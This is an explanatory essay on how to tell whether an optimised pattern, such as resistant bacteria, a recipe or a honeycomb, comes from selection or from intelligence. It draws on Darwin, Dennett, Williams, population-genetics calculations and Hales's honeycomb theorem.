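# Adaptive fitness versus intelligence: how to tell which explains an optimised pattern

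## Two explanations for things that look designed

Adaptive fitness and intelligence can each explain why something reaches a far better outcome than a random alternative would. A honeycomb stores a lot of honey using very little wax. A strain of bacteria survives a drug that used to kill it. A traditional recipe takes the poison out of a root. These are all optimising patterns. The explanation for such a pattern may be intelligence, if somebody worked out how to get the result, or adaptive fitness, if the better of many variants lasted or left more copies and the fit built up without anybody working it out. Biologists, philosophers, economists and animal psychologists all have to decide between these explanations, and the pattern often looks the same either way.

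Bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic and a hacker who breaks into a secure system both get past a defence, but only the hacker predicts anything. Copying errors make some bacteria slightly different from the rest. The drug kills most of the bacteria, but a few have errors that happen to keep the drug out or break it down. Those cells go on dividing, and after some generations most of the population carries the change. No cell did anything because of what it would lead to. The hacker reads the program, guesses that an over-long password would spill into memory it should never reach, and types one in because of that guess.

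The hacker and bacteria examples come from *Optimisation* (Douglas, 2026), a short essay that Raymond Douglas, a researcher on agency, posted on 12 May 2026. Douglas offers them as an illustration and documents neither case. Real hackers also blur the distinction. A common technique is to feed a program millions of random inputs and keep whichever ones crash it, which is much closer to what happens in the bacteria. The labels therefore apply to processes, and the same person can use both kinds.

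### Fitness, selection, prediction, intelligence

Fitness is how well a variant survives and reproduces, or how readily people keep and copy it, relative to its rivals in a given environment. The same variant's fitness can therefore change with its environment. For example, a mutation that lets a bacterium survive a drug may make it grow more slowly than its rivals where there is no drug.

Selection is the process in which variants that do better last longer or multiply more, without anyone having to foresee the result. Selective optimisation is improvement through this process, by trying variants and keeping those whose actual results were better. Predictive optimisation is choosing an action because a model of the world indicates that it will bring about the outcome. A world model is any information inside a system about what would follow from its possible actions. Selection has to wait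 for actual consequences, such as death, bankruptcy or illness, before the better variant can gain on the worse one. Prediction relies on an estimate of the consequences instead, and that estimate can be wrong.

Douglas warns that people who mistake a selected thing for a predicting one will make several errors. They will expect it to cope with new conditions, though selection tends to produce things that work badly outside the conditions that shaped them. They will assume it intended the result. They will also look for the thinking behind it, find none because the search took place over many generations, and so underrate how well optimised it is. These claims are plausible, but the essay gives no data for them. The claim about new conditions matters most for telling the two explanations apart, and only experiments can establish how far it holds.

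The division is not clean either, as the essay concedes. A dog breeder has an aim in view, yet the improvement comes from breeding some puppies and not others. Selective processes also produced the world's predictors, most obviously human brains. People also disagree about which processes count as selective. Douglas includes gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks by many small corrections. One reader objected that gradient descent has no population of rivals and no culling, and another replied that it can be seen as picking the best of all the possible small steps. Both descriptions seem fair, so the selective class has some clear members but no sharp boundary.

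Intelligence is harder to define. Dennett (1992), in *Verbal Language as a Communicative System*, defines it as the capacity to extract information from the world and put it to good use, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. Winfield (2017), in *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, reports that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected 70 definitions and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is closer, but an animal with a separate inborn routine for each of a hundred environments would count as intelligent, and selection could have supplied every one of those routines. A narrower definition is more useful here, in which intelligence is a system's capacity to find ways to an outcome in situations for which it was given no ready-made response. Systems can have this capacity to different degrees.

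Many people also take intelligence to include judging which ends deserve pursuit, which this sense leaves out. The philosopher Sasha Mudd draws on Kant to argue that reason can make such judgements, whereas Hume held that reason only serves ends set by the passions. Downes (2026) summarises Mudd's argument and disagrees with it in *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*. Mudd may be right about human reason, but researchers can study whether a bird, a firm or a bacterium can find new means to an end without settling who chose the end.

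### Paley, Darwin and Williams

For a long time, design was the only serious explanation for things that look designed. William Paley, an English clergyman, argued in 1802 that anyone who finds a watch infers a watchmaker, and that living things show the same contrivance. According to the article *Teleonomy*, Paley suggested that an intelligent creator was necessary because no other cause could produce this effect. This is an argument by elimination, so it fails once someone proposes another possible cause.

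Darwin added a second explanation in 1859. If organisms vary in heritable ways, and some of the variations affect survival and reproduction, the useful ones accumulate and the result looks like design. *Natural Induction* states that Darwin showed at least one natural process can produce adaptive organisation without a designer, and that whether there are others is a further question. Some contrivances, such as watches, still come from minds, so contrivance alone no longer shows which explanation is right. Deciding between them takes another kind of evidence.

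A nineteenth-century reviewer of a natural-theology treatise, *Chemistry, Meteorology, and the Function of Digestion*, used a painter to illustrate what kind of evidence separates design from luck. The painter throws a sponge at the canvas and happens to produce a perfect likeness. Anyone who saw only the picture would wrongly credit it to elaborate design. If the painter repeated the feat in other pictures, the case for intention would be stronger. If the painter also varied the colours and the throw to suit different subjects, the results would be harder still to attribute to luck. The property at stake is now called counterfactual robustness, which means that the outcome would still have been reached if conditions had been different in specified ways.

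Biologists, meanwhile, had the opposite problem, since selection was now such a good explanation that they could apply it to anything. In 1966 the American evolutionary biologist George Williams objected that adaptation is "a special and onerous concept that should not be used unnecessarily" (quoted in Lewens 2008, *Adaptation*). A screwdriver is good for levering the lid off a paint tin, but nobody made screwdrivers for that. Similarly, a trait may help its bearer today even if selection never favoured it for that effect. Biologists therefore distinguish an adaptive trait, which raises fitness now, from an adaptation, which exists because selection favoured earlier versions of it for an effect they had.

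The philosopher Elliott Sober gave a stricter version in 1984. He defined a trait as an adaptation for a task if it spread through the population because it helped its bearers with that task and they did better as a result. Lewens tests this definition with an absurd case. A fox is born with fully working wings, catches more chickens than its rivals, and leaves winged descendants until all the foxes fly. The wings are an adaptation for flying on Sober's definition, even though selection only spread them and didn't build them. Some biologists want the word to imply gradual shaping as well. Others ignore a trait's history and call it an adaptation if it is the fittest of a stated set of variants.

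Lewens also reports a 1985 complaint by the palaeontologist Daniel Fisher that if "adaptation" means "product of selection", then "selection explains adaptation" is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Lewens responds by making the claim about particular things, such as that selection explains eyes or that it explains wings, either of which could have been false. Similarly, calling a honeycomb or a recipe an adaptation already assumes that selection rather than intelligence produced it, so "optimising pattern" is the better name until there is evidence of how it arose.

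Williams's rule concerns where a trait came from. When an organism uses the trait now, it is executing an adaptation rather than aiming at fitness, a point usually credited to John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. The essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, which refers to their 1992 chapter, illustrates this with taste buds. Sugar and fat were scarce for most of human prehistory, and people who liked them ate better and left more descendants. Ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment, but taste buds respond as before, to the eater's harm. A person whose deliberate goal was to spread copies of their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. Taste buds do not adjust to the new foods, just as a Phillips screwdriver, though designed to turn screws, does not change shape to fit a flat-head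 screw.

The taste-bud case also involves intelligence. A person who craves chocolate can plan how to get it by finding out which shop is open, borrowing the money and taking another road. The craving is an adaptation to a past environment, while the route to the shop comes from prediction. Since one person can have both, it makes more sense to ask whether adaptation or intelligence explains a single behaviour than to ask it about a whole animal.

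### Dennett's ladder

The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career on the cases between the bacteria and the hacker. In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, Dennett (1974) argued that a theory of these cases must not explain intelligence by means of more intelligence, for example by putting clever little men at the controls of the nervous system. Darwin's theory was his model of an explanation that meets this condition. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) then described what he calls a tower, with the same operation of generating and testing candidates on every floor.

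Darwinian creatures are at the lowest level. Mutation and recombination generate them blindly, those that suit their environment survive and reproduce, and each individual keeps the design it was born with. At the next level are Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, which can change their behaviour within a lifetime. They try one action after another, and inborn reinforcers make them repeat some of them. This flexibility helped only the creatures whose reinforcers happened to favour good actions. The process is still selection, but among actions, and it works only after an action has had consequences, so an early mistake can be fatal.

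A Popperian creature tries out actions internally and discards the worst before it acts. As Karl Popper put it, this lets our hypotheses die in our stead. Dennett insists that the internal test is worthless unless the creature carries a good deal of information about the outside world, and that a theorist who posits such information must explain how it got there without appealing to miracles. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, equip themselves with tools that others made, and Dennett counts words among the most important of these. The hacker is a Gregorian creature, since hardly anyone breaks into a system without manuals and tricks that somebody else wrote down.

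Predictive optimisation begins with the Popperians, but intelligence in the working sense begins a little lower. A rat that has never seen a lever might discover, after an hour of scrabbling about, that pressing it brings food. The rat has then found a solution that nothing supplied in advance, possibly without predicting anything. Treating "intelligent" and "predictive" as synonyms would obscure this case.

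Dennett never meant the floors to be sharply separated. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, he calls the four creatures cartoons and sketches some steps between the Skinnerian and the Popperian. His example is the Garcia effect, in which a rat learns from a single bad experience to avoid food with a certain smell. Dennett judges the mechanism a crude substitute for a more comprehending model. The rat seems to update an internal model immediately, but it relies so heavily on smell that an experimenter can easily fool it. He suggests that simple Popperian creatures may rank their options by similar flashes of liking and disgust. This is a sketch, as he admits, and not a tested theory.

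He finds competence without comprehension from bacteria upwards, meaning that they do the right thing without any understanding of why it is right. Comprehension, where it appears, is partial and variable, including in people.

### Selection and control

The distinction between selection and control does not match this one, although it sounds as if it should. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, divides optimisers by how many possibilities they can try. A selection process can produce any candidate, score it, discard it and try another, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets a single path, as in his standard example of a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and adjusts its fins but cannot take back a turn. The essay *Control vs Selection* contrasts this with a device that could teleport its owner to any point in space and back, and so find the target by visiting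 places and comparing them.

Demski's examples show that both selection and control can be simple or sophisticated. A thermostat is a very simple controller, and a guided missile may carry a simple world model and steer by formula without any search. A chess program also acts as a controller, since every move in a real game counts and can't be taken back. But it chooses each move by comparing a great many possible moves, which is selection in his sense and the source of its strength. A sieve selects, and so does an architect who compares ten blueprints before construction begins. The word "selection" thus covers both the culling of actual variants and comparison inside a model, but only the culling competes with intelligence as an explanation.

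Natural selection doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between selection and control. Demski considers it obviously a selection process, but notes that it differs from an ordinary search, in which the intermediate results don't matter. In natural selection, every organism lives or dies, each generation has to start from the survivors of the last, and the process never produces a final answer. He suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a thing rather than two kinds of thing, and says he is still somewhat confused.

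One part of his analysis is useful regardless, namely that saying something optimises means comparing it with what else could have happened. A search over a given list has its alternatives on the list, but a missile or a foraging bird makes only one flight, so the observer has to decide which other flights to count as possible. Any claim that a result is "far better than a random alternative" depends on a decision like this, and two observers who disagree about whether a pattern is impressive may have different alternatives in mind.

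### The product, the maker and the process

A paper wasp chews wood fibre into pulp and builds a comb of six-sided cells. People who ask whether intelligence is involved may be asking about the nest, the wasp, or the lineage she descends from.

A wasp's nest isn't intelligent, however well it works, because it does nothing when the branch beneath it cracks. Whether the wasp is intelligent is an open question. She may have some grasp of what a sound nest requires, which would let her build one by an unusual route, or each stage of the structure may simply trigger the next bout of building. In the wasp's lineage, better builders left more offspring over successive generations. On Darwin's account, nothing in that process looks ahead, though some theorists hold that evolution itself learns.

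Whether a maker is intelligent is a separate question from whether the process that shaped it was intelligent. A welding robot that repeats a fixed sequence all day is an unintelligent maker designed by intelligent engineers. Human beings are intelligent makers shaped by a blind process. A chess program is a product when the question is about its programmers and a maker when the question is about its moves. The resistant bacteria have no separate maker, only the cells and the process that selected them.

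Confusing the questions leads to some well-known mistakes. Paley inferred an intelligent maker directly from the product. The reverse mistake is to argue that because evolution is blind, the bird cannot know what it is doing. Douglas gives a political example. People who say that "the system" exists to stop them from ever owning a house may be right that their circumstances work against them, but wrong to assume that a group of planners arranged this and could decide to stop.

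Makers that work very differently inside can produce identical things. Dennett imagines a child who watches a weaverbird and copies its nest, using the same grasses in the same order. On film, the two would appear to be doing the same thing. He supposes that the bird runs a set of narrow routines on the spy's principle of need-to-know, each with just enough information for its own part of the job. That design works very well while the environment stays regular. The alternative is to organise a system like a commando team, in which every member knows the whole plan and can improvise when something goes wrong, which is the only time the two designs behave differently.

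### The deflationary claim

The claim to test is that fitness alone explains many optimising patterns. If there are variants, the better ones persist or multiply, and this continues for enough rounds, we should expect the pattern, and adding an intelligence would explain nothing more. The claim can't be extended to all optimising patterns, because the hacker is a counterexample. It is also compatible with selection having produced intelligent creatures, whose actions would then have to be explained by their intelligence as well.

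Dennett supports something close to it as a matter of method. The primatologist Frans de Waal wrote that if chimpanzees behave like people, the simplest assumption is that the underlying psychology is similar too. Dennett agrees that this is the simplest assumption but recommends setting it aside. He argues that competence without comprehension is so common in nature that the lack of human-level comprehension should be the null hypothesis. This seems right as a starting point, but it is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a chimpanzee could lack human-level comprehension and still have a great deal of intelligence in the working sense.

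Douglas suggests, more boldly, that most of the optimisation in culture still came from selection after cultural evolution took off, since people did not know why their food preparation tricks and social norms worked. It is easy to believe that they often did not know, but the claim that selection produced most of the optimisation is a guess, because nobody has measured how much it contributed.

The deflationary explanation, that selection produced the pattern, also needs evidence. Under Williams's rule, a pattern that no intelligence produced is not necessarily an adaptation, because it may be luck or a side effect of something else. Anyone who credits selection needs some reason to think that there were variants, that the better ones lasted, and that there was enough time. To credit intelligence, one has to find a kind of success that the selection history (the range of conditions in which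 earlier versions had to succeed) did not already cover. For the wasp, that would mean sound repairs to a kind of damage that her ancestors never met.

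## How much selection alone can produce

Selection can explain a pattern only if it could have produced it. In 1970 the American biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection. The individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that made the parents successful. The resistant bacteria meet all three conditions. Recipes can meet them too, if cooks vary them, keep the versions that make fewer people ill and teach those versions to others.

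### Cumulative selection

Inheritance matters because it lets small successes add up. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates this with an imaginary combination lock borrowed from Richard Dawkins. The lock has 23 wheels, each with the letters A to Z, and opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone who spins every wheel once a second, and starts afresh after each failure, faces 26²³ combinations and should expect to need about 10²⁵ years. Someone who leaves each wheel alone once it shows the right letter should need about 26 tries per wheel, even if they work through the wheels one at a time. At one try a second, that comes to 598 seconds, or about 10 minutes.

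Pure luck is a poor explanation for anything complicated, however large the population. A billion random tries are enough to find a particular sequence of about 6 letters. A billion people making a billion tries each would find one of about 12, because every extra letter multiplies the number of tries needed by 26.

The example favours selection by assuming that partial success can be detected. A good combination lock gives no sign when only some of the wheels are right, so thieves can't solve it one wheel at a time. Small successes add up only where each already brings some benefit. A light-sensitive membrane, for instance, has to be useful to an animal long before the animal has anything like an eye.

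Arthur argues that cumulative selection can happen without a population or reproduction. It's enough that a thing's features vary at random, that some of its states last longer than others, and that the variation is slow enough for some gains to last until others can build on them. He calls the limit on the speed of variation the error threshold. The lock would be past this threshold if the correct wheels kept slipping. On his account, Lewontin's conditions are a special case in which the thing that changes is a population and reproduction preserves the gains.

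Arthur's clearest example is Pando, a grove of quaking aspen that covers about 40 hectares and is a single organism with one root system. New stems grow within 30 or 40 metres of old ones, and stems last longer on good soil away from grazing animals. Over thousands of years, the grove's shape comes to suit the ground, even though there is only one grove and it has no offspring. If new stems could grow anywhere, a good patch would fill only by luck and the gains would not build up.

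Biologists call random change drift, rather than selection, if it makes no difference to what lasts. Repeated filtering can't produce anything better than the best of the original items unless something new appears between rounds. If someone pours gravel through finer and finer meshes, only the smallest stones reach the bottom, but the last mesh alone would have let through the same stones. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* applies a similar argument to recruitment, where filtering works badly if a job demands many rare qualities at once. For example, if three unrelated skills each occur in one candidate in a hundred, an employer would need about a million candidates to find one with all three. Training avoids this problem by giving people skills they lack.

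Arthur concedes that his conditions are very general and that perhaps too many processes meet them. He includes the training of neural networks and Gaia, the idea that life and the Earth's environment regulate each other. Dawkins had objected to Gaia because there is only one Earth and it has no daughter planets. That objection no longer holds if Arthur is right, but someone still has to show that the Earth's more stable states arose and lasted in the way he describes. Meeting the conditions only makes selection a possible explanation. Arthur himself excludes some kinds of improvement, such as learning French, because people don't learn it by speaking gibberish to French people until they reply.

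### Measuring optimisation in bits

It would help to know how much selection a pattern requires. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, proposed a measure. His method is to rank the possible outcomes from best to worst and find what fraction are at least as good as the actual one. The amount of optimisation in bits is the number of times the full set must be halved to reach that fraction. If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the actual one, the actual outcome embodies 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

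Suppose a machine has ten two-way switches, which gives 1,024 settings, and runs well on only one of them. A worker who doesn't know how the machine works can try every setting and keep the best. An engineer can read the wiring diagram and set the switches correctly the first time. Both methods produce the same 10 bits of optimisation, so we can't tell from the amount of optimisation which method was used.

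The number does let us work out what selection would have needed. If the machine shows no improvement until all ten switches are right, blind testing takes hundreds of tries. If each correct switch makes it run a little better, the worker can test the switches one by one and finish in about ten. A 40-bit pattern with no useful intermediate stages would need something like a trillion variants, which is far too many for villages trying out recipes but feasible for molecules. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak describe starting with 6 trillion proteins, each with a random stretch of 80 amino acids, and selecting those that bound to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They chose the goal but didn't work out any of the sequences, and they found four new ATP-binding proteins. If the library held no others, four in 6 trillion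 is about 40 bits, though the real figure is probably lower because the procedure may have missed some.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, the observer has to fix a goal in advance. Thirty coin tosses always produce some string, and a mind that had wanted exactly that string would have achieved 30 bits. Second, the result depends on what would have happened by default. Arthur makes a similar point about complexity, which he measures by how long a random search would take. A slight increase in limb length is easy to reach by chance, but growing two limbs from none is not, so the starting point matters as much as the finished animal. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of such measures, imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet pressing the first scores as vastly more optimisation.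 The reader objected that the measure ignores how the outcome came about, and that objection also applies to using the measure to tell selection from intelligence.

Biologists have a similar measure, functional information. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* describes it as the information a system needs to perform a function to a given degree. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) measure the information selection adds to a genome by comparing where evolution leads with and without selection. Specifying one of the four DNA letters takes 2 bits, so if selection fixes the letter at each of n places, it adds 2n bits. If the same history ran again, those places would have the same letters, and the rest of the sequence would probably differ.

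Selection can also add only a limited number of bits per generation. If two parents have 16 offspring and only 2 breed, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* counts this as 3 bits of selection pressure, because one in eight offspring breeds. Some earlier calculations implied that a population could gain little more information than this per generation. Hledík and colleagues show that such strict limits hold only when selection is very strong. When selection is weak, a population of N individuals can gain up to N times as much information for the same variation in fitness. The bit count alone will therefore seldom rule selection out, and time and the available routes are usually better grounds for doubt.

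### How fast a better variant spreads

Suppose one individual in a population of 100,000 carries a new mutation, and carriers have on average 3% more offspring than the rest. Geneticists write this advantage as s = 0.03 and the population size as N.

Most mutations of this kind disappear. If the number of offspring varies at random around an average of 1.03, the first carrier has about a 36% chance of leaving none. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains how the statistician R. A. Fisher simplified the problem by studying the carriers separately from the rest of the population while they are rare. Let p be the chance that a carrier's line survives. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring die out. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for independent chance events), then 1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p). For small s, p is close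 to 2s, so a mutation with s = 0.03 has about a 6% chance of fixation, which means spreading to the whole population.

The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at about 1 to 100,000 and reaches about 100,000 to 1 near the end. It grows by a factor of 1.03 each generation, so the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, or 768. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky (2007) uses this case and two others to show how slow natural selection is. The table also gives the time each case would take for a species with 20-year generations and for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes.

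| Advantage (s) | Population (N) | Chance of fixation | Generations if it fixes | At 20 years each | At 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100,000 | 6% | 768 | about 15,000 years | 11 days |
| 3% | 500,000 | 6% | 875 | about 17,500 years | 12 days |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2,763 | about 55,000 years | 38 days |

These figures assume a large, freely mixing population of constant size, a single original carrier, a small and constant advantage, and no competing beneficial mutation. The 6% also depends on how much individuals vary in their number of offspring. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general rule, in which the chance of fixation is 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. That variance is about 1 in the simple model. In a species where a few lucky individuals produce most of the young, it might be 4, and the chance of fixation would fall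 to 1.5%.

A suitable mutation can take longer to appear than to spread. Yudkowsky supposes a population of a million and one copying error per hundred million DNA letters per generation. A particular change then appears about once in a hundred generations. If each mutant has a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, the first to succeed would take about 1,700 generations on average to appear and about 900 more to spread. At the same error rate, a billion bacteria would produce ten such mutants in every generation. Their larger populations and shorter generations both help bacteria evolve drug resistance quickly. A drug that kills nearly every ordinary cell also gives resistant cells an advantage far too large for these formulas to apply.

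Such estimates can rule out genetic selection in some cases. If a new skill became universal among 100,000 people within a thousand years, or 50 generations, a gene would have needed an advantage of more than 50% to spread that fast. Learning from other people would be a far better explanation, though it wouldn't show whether anyone had understood why the skill worked.

### What selection cannot easily do

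Selection cannot easily produce parts that are useless without one another. Yudkowsky imagines a gene B that gives a 5% advantage only to individuals who also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is only 0.05%, and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Usually A has to be useful by itself and spread first, which may take a thousand generations, before B can spread. A programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because she can make one part in anticipation of another that doesn't exist yet. One reader objected that blind testing may still be worthwhile if each trial takes few enough resources. That seems right, though it applies much better to bacteria than to elephants.

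It is harder still if the first change does harm. Biologists picture fitness as a landscape in which better designs stand higher, and a fitness valley is a stretch of worse designs between two good ones. Arthur illustrates the problem with a word game in which the player turns HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time. If any string of letters is allowed, four changes are enough. If every step has to be a real word, the player needs a longer route, such as HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL, and some pairs of words have no route between them. The stricter rule applies to organisms, since each intermediate form has to survive. A human builder can accept a useless stage, such as a half-built arch on wooden supports, because she knows what will come next.

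Populations do sometimes cross valleys. Both changes may occur in the same individual, but at Yudkowsky's error rate, a particular pair would arise together only about once every 10 billion generations in a population of a million. A slightly harmful change may persist by chance until the second one occurs, or the environment may change so that the valley disappears. Some biologists hold that new mutations remove most such obstacles in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* treats this as an open empirical question, because the right mutations have to occur while the environment stays stable.

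In a small population, chance differences in how many offspring individuals have can outweigh a very small genetic advantage. As a rough test, this happens when the population size N times the advantage s is well below 1. In a population of 1,000, an advantage of 1 in 100,000 gives Ns = 0.01. If mutation turns each of two versions of a gene into the other equally often, Hledík and colleagues' approximation implies that the better version would have an average frequency of about 50.5%, compared with 50% without selection.

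Many such genes together can still make a trait well adapted, even when each gene looks nearly random. The same researchers simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each with an Ns of 0.4, that all affected one trait. Selection added less than a tenth of a bit to each gene but 88 bits to the trait as a whole, which corresponds to having the better version of about two-thirds of the genes instead of half.

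Selection also can't prepare a lineage for conditions it has never met, except by accident. A bacterium may happen to resist a drug that nobody has invented yet, but the drug played no part in its ancestors' success. In some models, however, evolving populations generalise to new conditions, so traits that worked in the past may help in a wider range of conditions than one would guess.

### Lucky survivors

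Filtering can also leave someone who looks skilled but isn't. Suppose 1,024 forecasters each predict ten yes-or-no events. One of them is right 90% of the time and the others guess. On average, about one of the 1,023 guessers will get all ten right, a record that embodies 10 bits. The skilled forecaster has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of getting all ten right. If all we know about someone is that they have a perfect record, the probability that they are the skilled forecaster is 0.349 / (0.349 + 0.999), or about 26%.

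Suppose this person then makes ten more predictions and gets those right as well. A guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so, while a skilled forecaster again has about a 35% chance. The probability that this person is skilled rises to about 99%. The new predictions are so informative because nobody used them to pick this person out of the crowd.

The first ten predictions raised the probability of skill from about 0.1% to 26%, but only because the group included a skilled forecaster. If all 1,024 had been guessing, there would still have been a 63% chance that at least one got all ten right, and that person's next prediction would have been no better than a coin toss.

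The number of people who started matters just as much. If there had been eight forecasters, one skilled and seven guessing, ten correct calls out of ten would have meant a 98% probability of skill. The record is the same in both cases, so an observer who meets only the survivors, as investors often do with fund managers, may not know which case applies.

### The charge of storytelling

Biologists can misuse selection as an explanation even when there was enough time and variation for it to act. In 1979 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin, who had set out the conditions for selection, accused many colleagues of noticing that a trait was useful, thinking of a reason why selection might have favoured it, and treating that reason as established. Critics call such explanations just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales, such as the one about how the leopard got its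 spots. Gould and Lewontin shared Williams's worry about inferring a trait's origin from its present use, and stressed that a trait may be a by-product of how bodies develop.

The charge is most damaging where no result could count against selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strong form of adaptationism, the view that selection alone is enough to explain most traits. Its supporters respond to a failed prediction by replacing the model with another that also relies on selection. They justify this by saying that our knowledge of nature is always imperfect. It often is, but someone who always reasons this way will never discover that a trait has another cause. The female orgasm is a disputed case. The anthropologist Donald Symons proposed that it exists because selection strongly favoured the male orgasm and the tissue responsible develops in embryos before the sexes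 diverge. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd reviewed the evidence and agreed with him.

Adaptationists reply that a good hypothesis about selection makes predictions that can fail, preferably numerical ones. The ratio of sons to daughters is a standard example. If males are scarce, a son will on average have more offspring than a daughter, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren until males are no longer scarce. The reverse happens when females are scarce, so the ratio settles at half and half. An equal ratio is weak evidence of selection, because in many species the shuffling of sex chromosomes would produce it anyway. Species in which brothers compete with one another for mates provide a better test. In W. D. Hamilton's simplest model, from 1967, the best proportion of sons is (n − 1)/2n, where n is the number of mothers who lay their eggs in the same place. Two mothers should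 each produce a quarter sons, and twenty should produce nearly half. Chromosome shuffling would give half in both cases. Some parasitic wasps produce a larger share of sons when more mothers lay together, as Hamilton's model predicts.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober turned this kind of comparison into a procedure in the 1990s. A biologist makes one model with only selection and another that adds influences such as drift or limits on development. Selection is a sufficient explanation if the first model matches the measurements numerically, fits all the individuals in the population equally well, and does better than the second. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that the two models usually differ in complexity, and that a more complex model tends to fit better whether or not it is true.

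Orzack and Sober searched the literature and found only four analyses that met this demanding standard by including both the numerical comparison and the check on individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biologists continue to publish claims that a trait is optimal without specifying any alternative, and the charge of storytelling still seems fair against those claims.

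## What the finished product can reveal

A claim that selection produced something needs a stated alternative, and so does a claim that intelligence did. Sometimes an observer can look at the finished thing but can't experiment on it, as with a fossil, an abandoned nest or a tool whose makers have died out. The observer then has to ask how probable the thing would be under each explanation. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining the answer with what the observer already believed:

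posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the two explanations before the observer looks at the evidence, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose someone thinks a nest is four times as likely to come from an inborn routine as from planning, so the odds of planning are 1 to 4. The nest turns out to have a feature that planning would produce 60% of the time and the routine only 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 12, so the odds of planning rise to 12 to 4, or 3 to 1. Dennett's advice to start by assuming a lack of human-level comprehension is about the prior odds.

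To test an explanation, we have to ask whether some rival makes the same evidence more probable. Showing that the explanation makes the evidence improbable isn't enough. Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, points out that good hypotheses often give a large body of observations a tiny probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but nobody concludes from this that the shuffle was unfair.

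### The perfect comb

Seen from the front, a honeycomb is a sheet of nearly regular hexagons. Hales (2000) proved in *The Honeycomb Conjecture* that no division of the plane into regions of equal area has less perimeter than the regular hexagonal tiling. Bees may work out which shape saves wax, or they may follow an inborn building routine that spread because colonies that wasted less wax did better.

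More exactly, if cells of area 1 fill the plane without gaps, and their walls are made of smooth curves, we can draw a circle on the plane and divide the length of wall inside it by the area of the cells inside it. As the circle grows, this ratio can never settle below the fourth root of 12, about 1.861. Hexagons reach that limit. Squares have a ratio of 2, about 7% more, and equilateral triangles need about 22% more wall than hexagons.

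In antiquity, Pappus of Alexandria compared only these three shapes. In 1943 the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth proved the result for convex cells, meaning cells without dents. His proof left out cells with curved walls, which were the most promising rivals because a circle encloses a given area with less perimeter than any other shape. A wall that bulges out of one cell dents the next, and Hales showed that the gain from the bulge never makes up for the loss from the dent.

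Suppose that intelligent bees and bees with a routine shaped by selection would each build such a comb with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If bees that placed wax at random would build such a comb with probability 0.0001, the comb favours either explanation over random building by 9,500 to 1. The comb's perfection is therefore strong evidence that something optimised it, but no evidence about whether that was intelligence or selection.

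The history of the subject fits this result, since the honeycomb's geometry was equally consistent with each explanation people gave for it. Colin MacLaurin admired the "sagacity of the bees" in 1743, and others in that century took the comb as evidence of purpose in the universe. Darwin later explained the hexagons by the success of the swarms that wasted least honey in making wax.

We also can't infer from the strength of Hales's theorem how hard anybody searched. Hexagons beat every other division of the plane, including infinitely many that no bee ever built. Räz (2020), in *The Silent Hexagon*, discusses a proposal that bees and hornets use sound to check their cells, because a regular cell resonates in a recognisable way. If so, the builders could recognise only regular shapes, and selection only had to favour hexagons over squares and triangles. Pappus's comparison of those three shapes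 would then be the relevant one, and Hales's much harder theorem would play no part in explaining the comb.

Real combs are also three-dimensional, with two layers of cells back to back, and each cell ends in three rhombuses. Fejes Tóth proved in 1964 that an end made of two hexagons and two rhombuses would always need less surface. The reduction is less than 0.35% of the area of a cell's opening, and Fejes Tóth himself called it illusory, because real cells are slightly irregular and have thick walls. Selection might never have favoured such a small reduction, and an intelligent builder might not have bothered with it, so this flaw, like the comb's perfection, doesn't show whether selection or intelligence produced the design.

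The bees' departure from Fejes Tóth's pattern may not even be a flaw. Räz describes a 1994 experiment in which the physicists Denis Weaire and Robert Phelan put a double layer of equal bubbles between two glass plates. When the foam contained little liquid, the bubbles formed Fejes Tóth's pattern. When the experimenters added liquid, which thickened the places where the films met, the bubbles suddenly switched to the bees' pattern. The best shape apparently depends on how thick the walls are, so we can't count a structure's imperfections without knowing which problem its shape solves.

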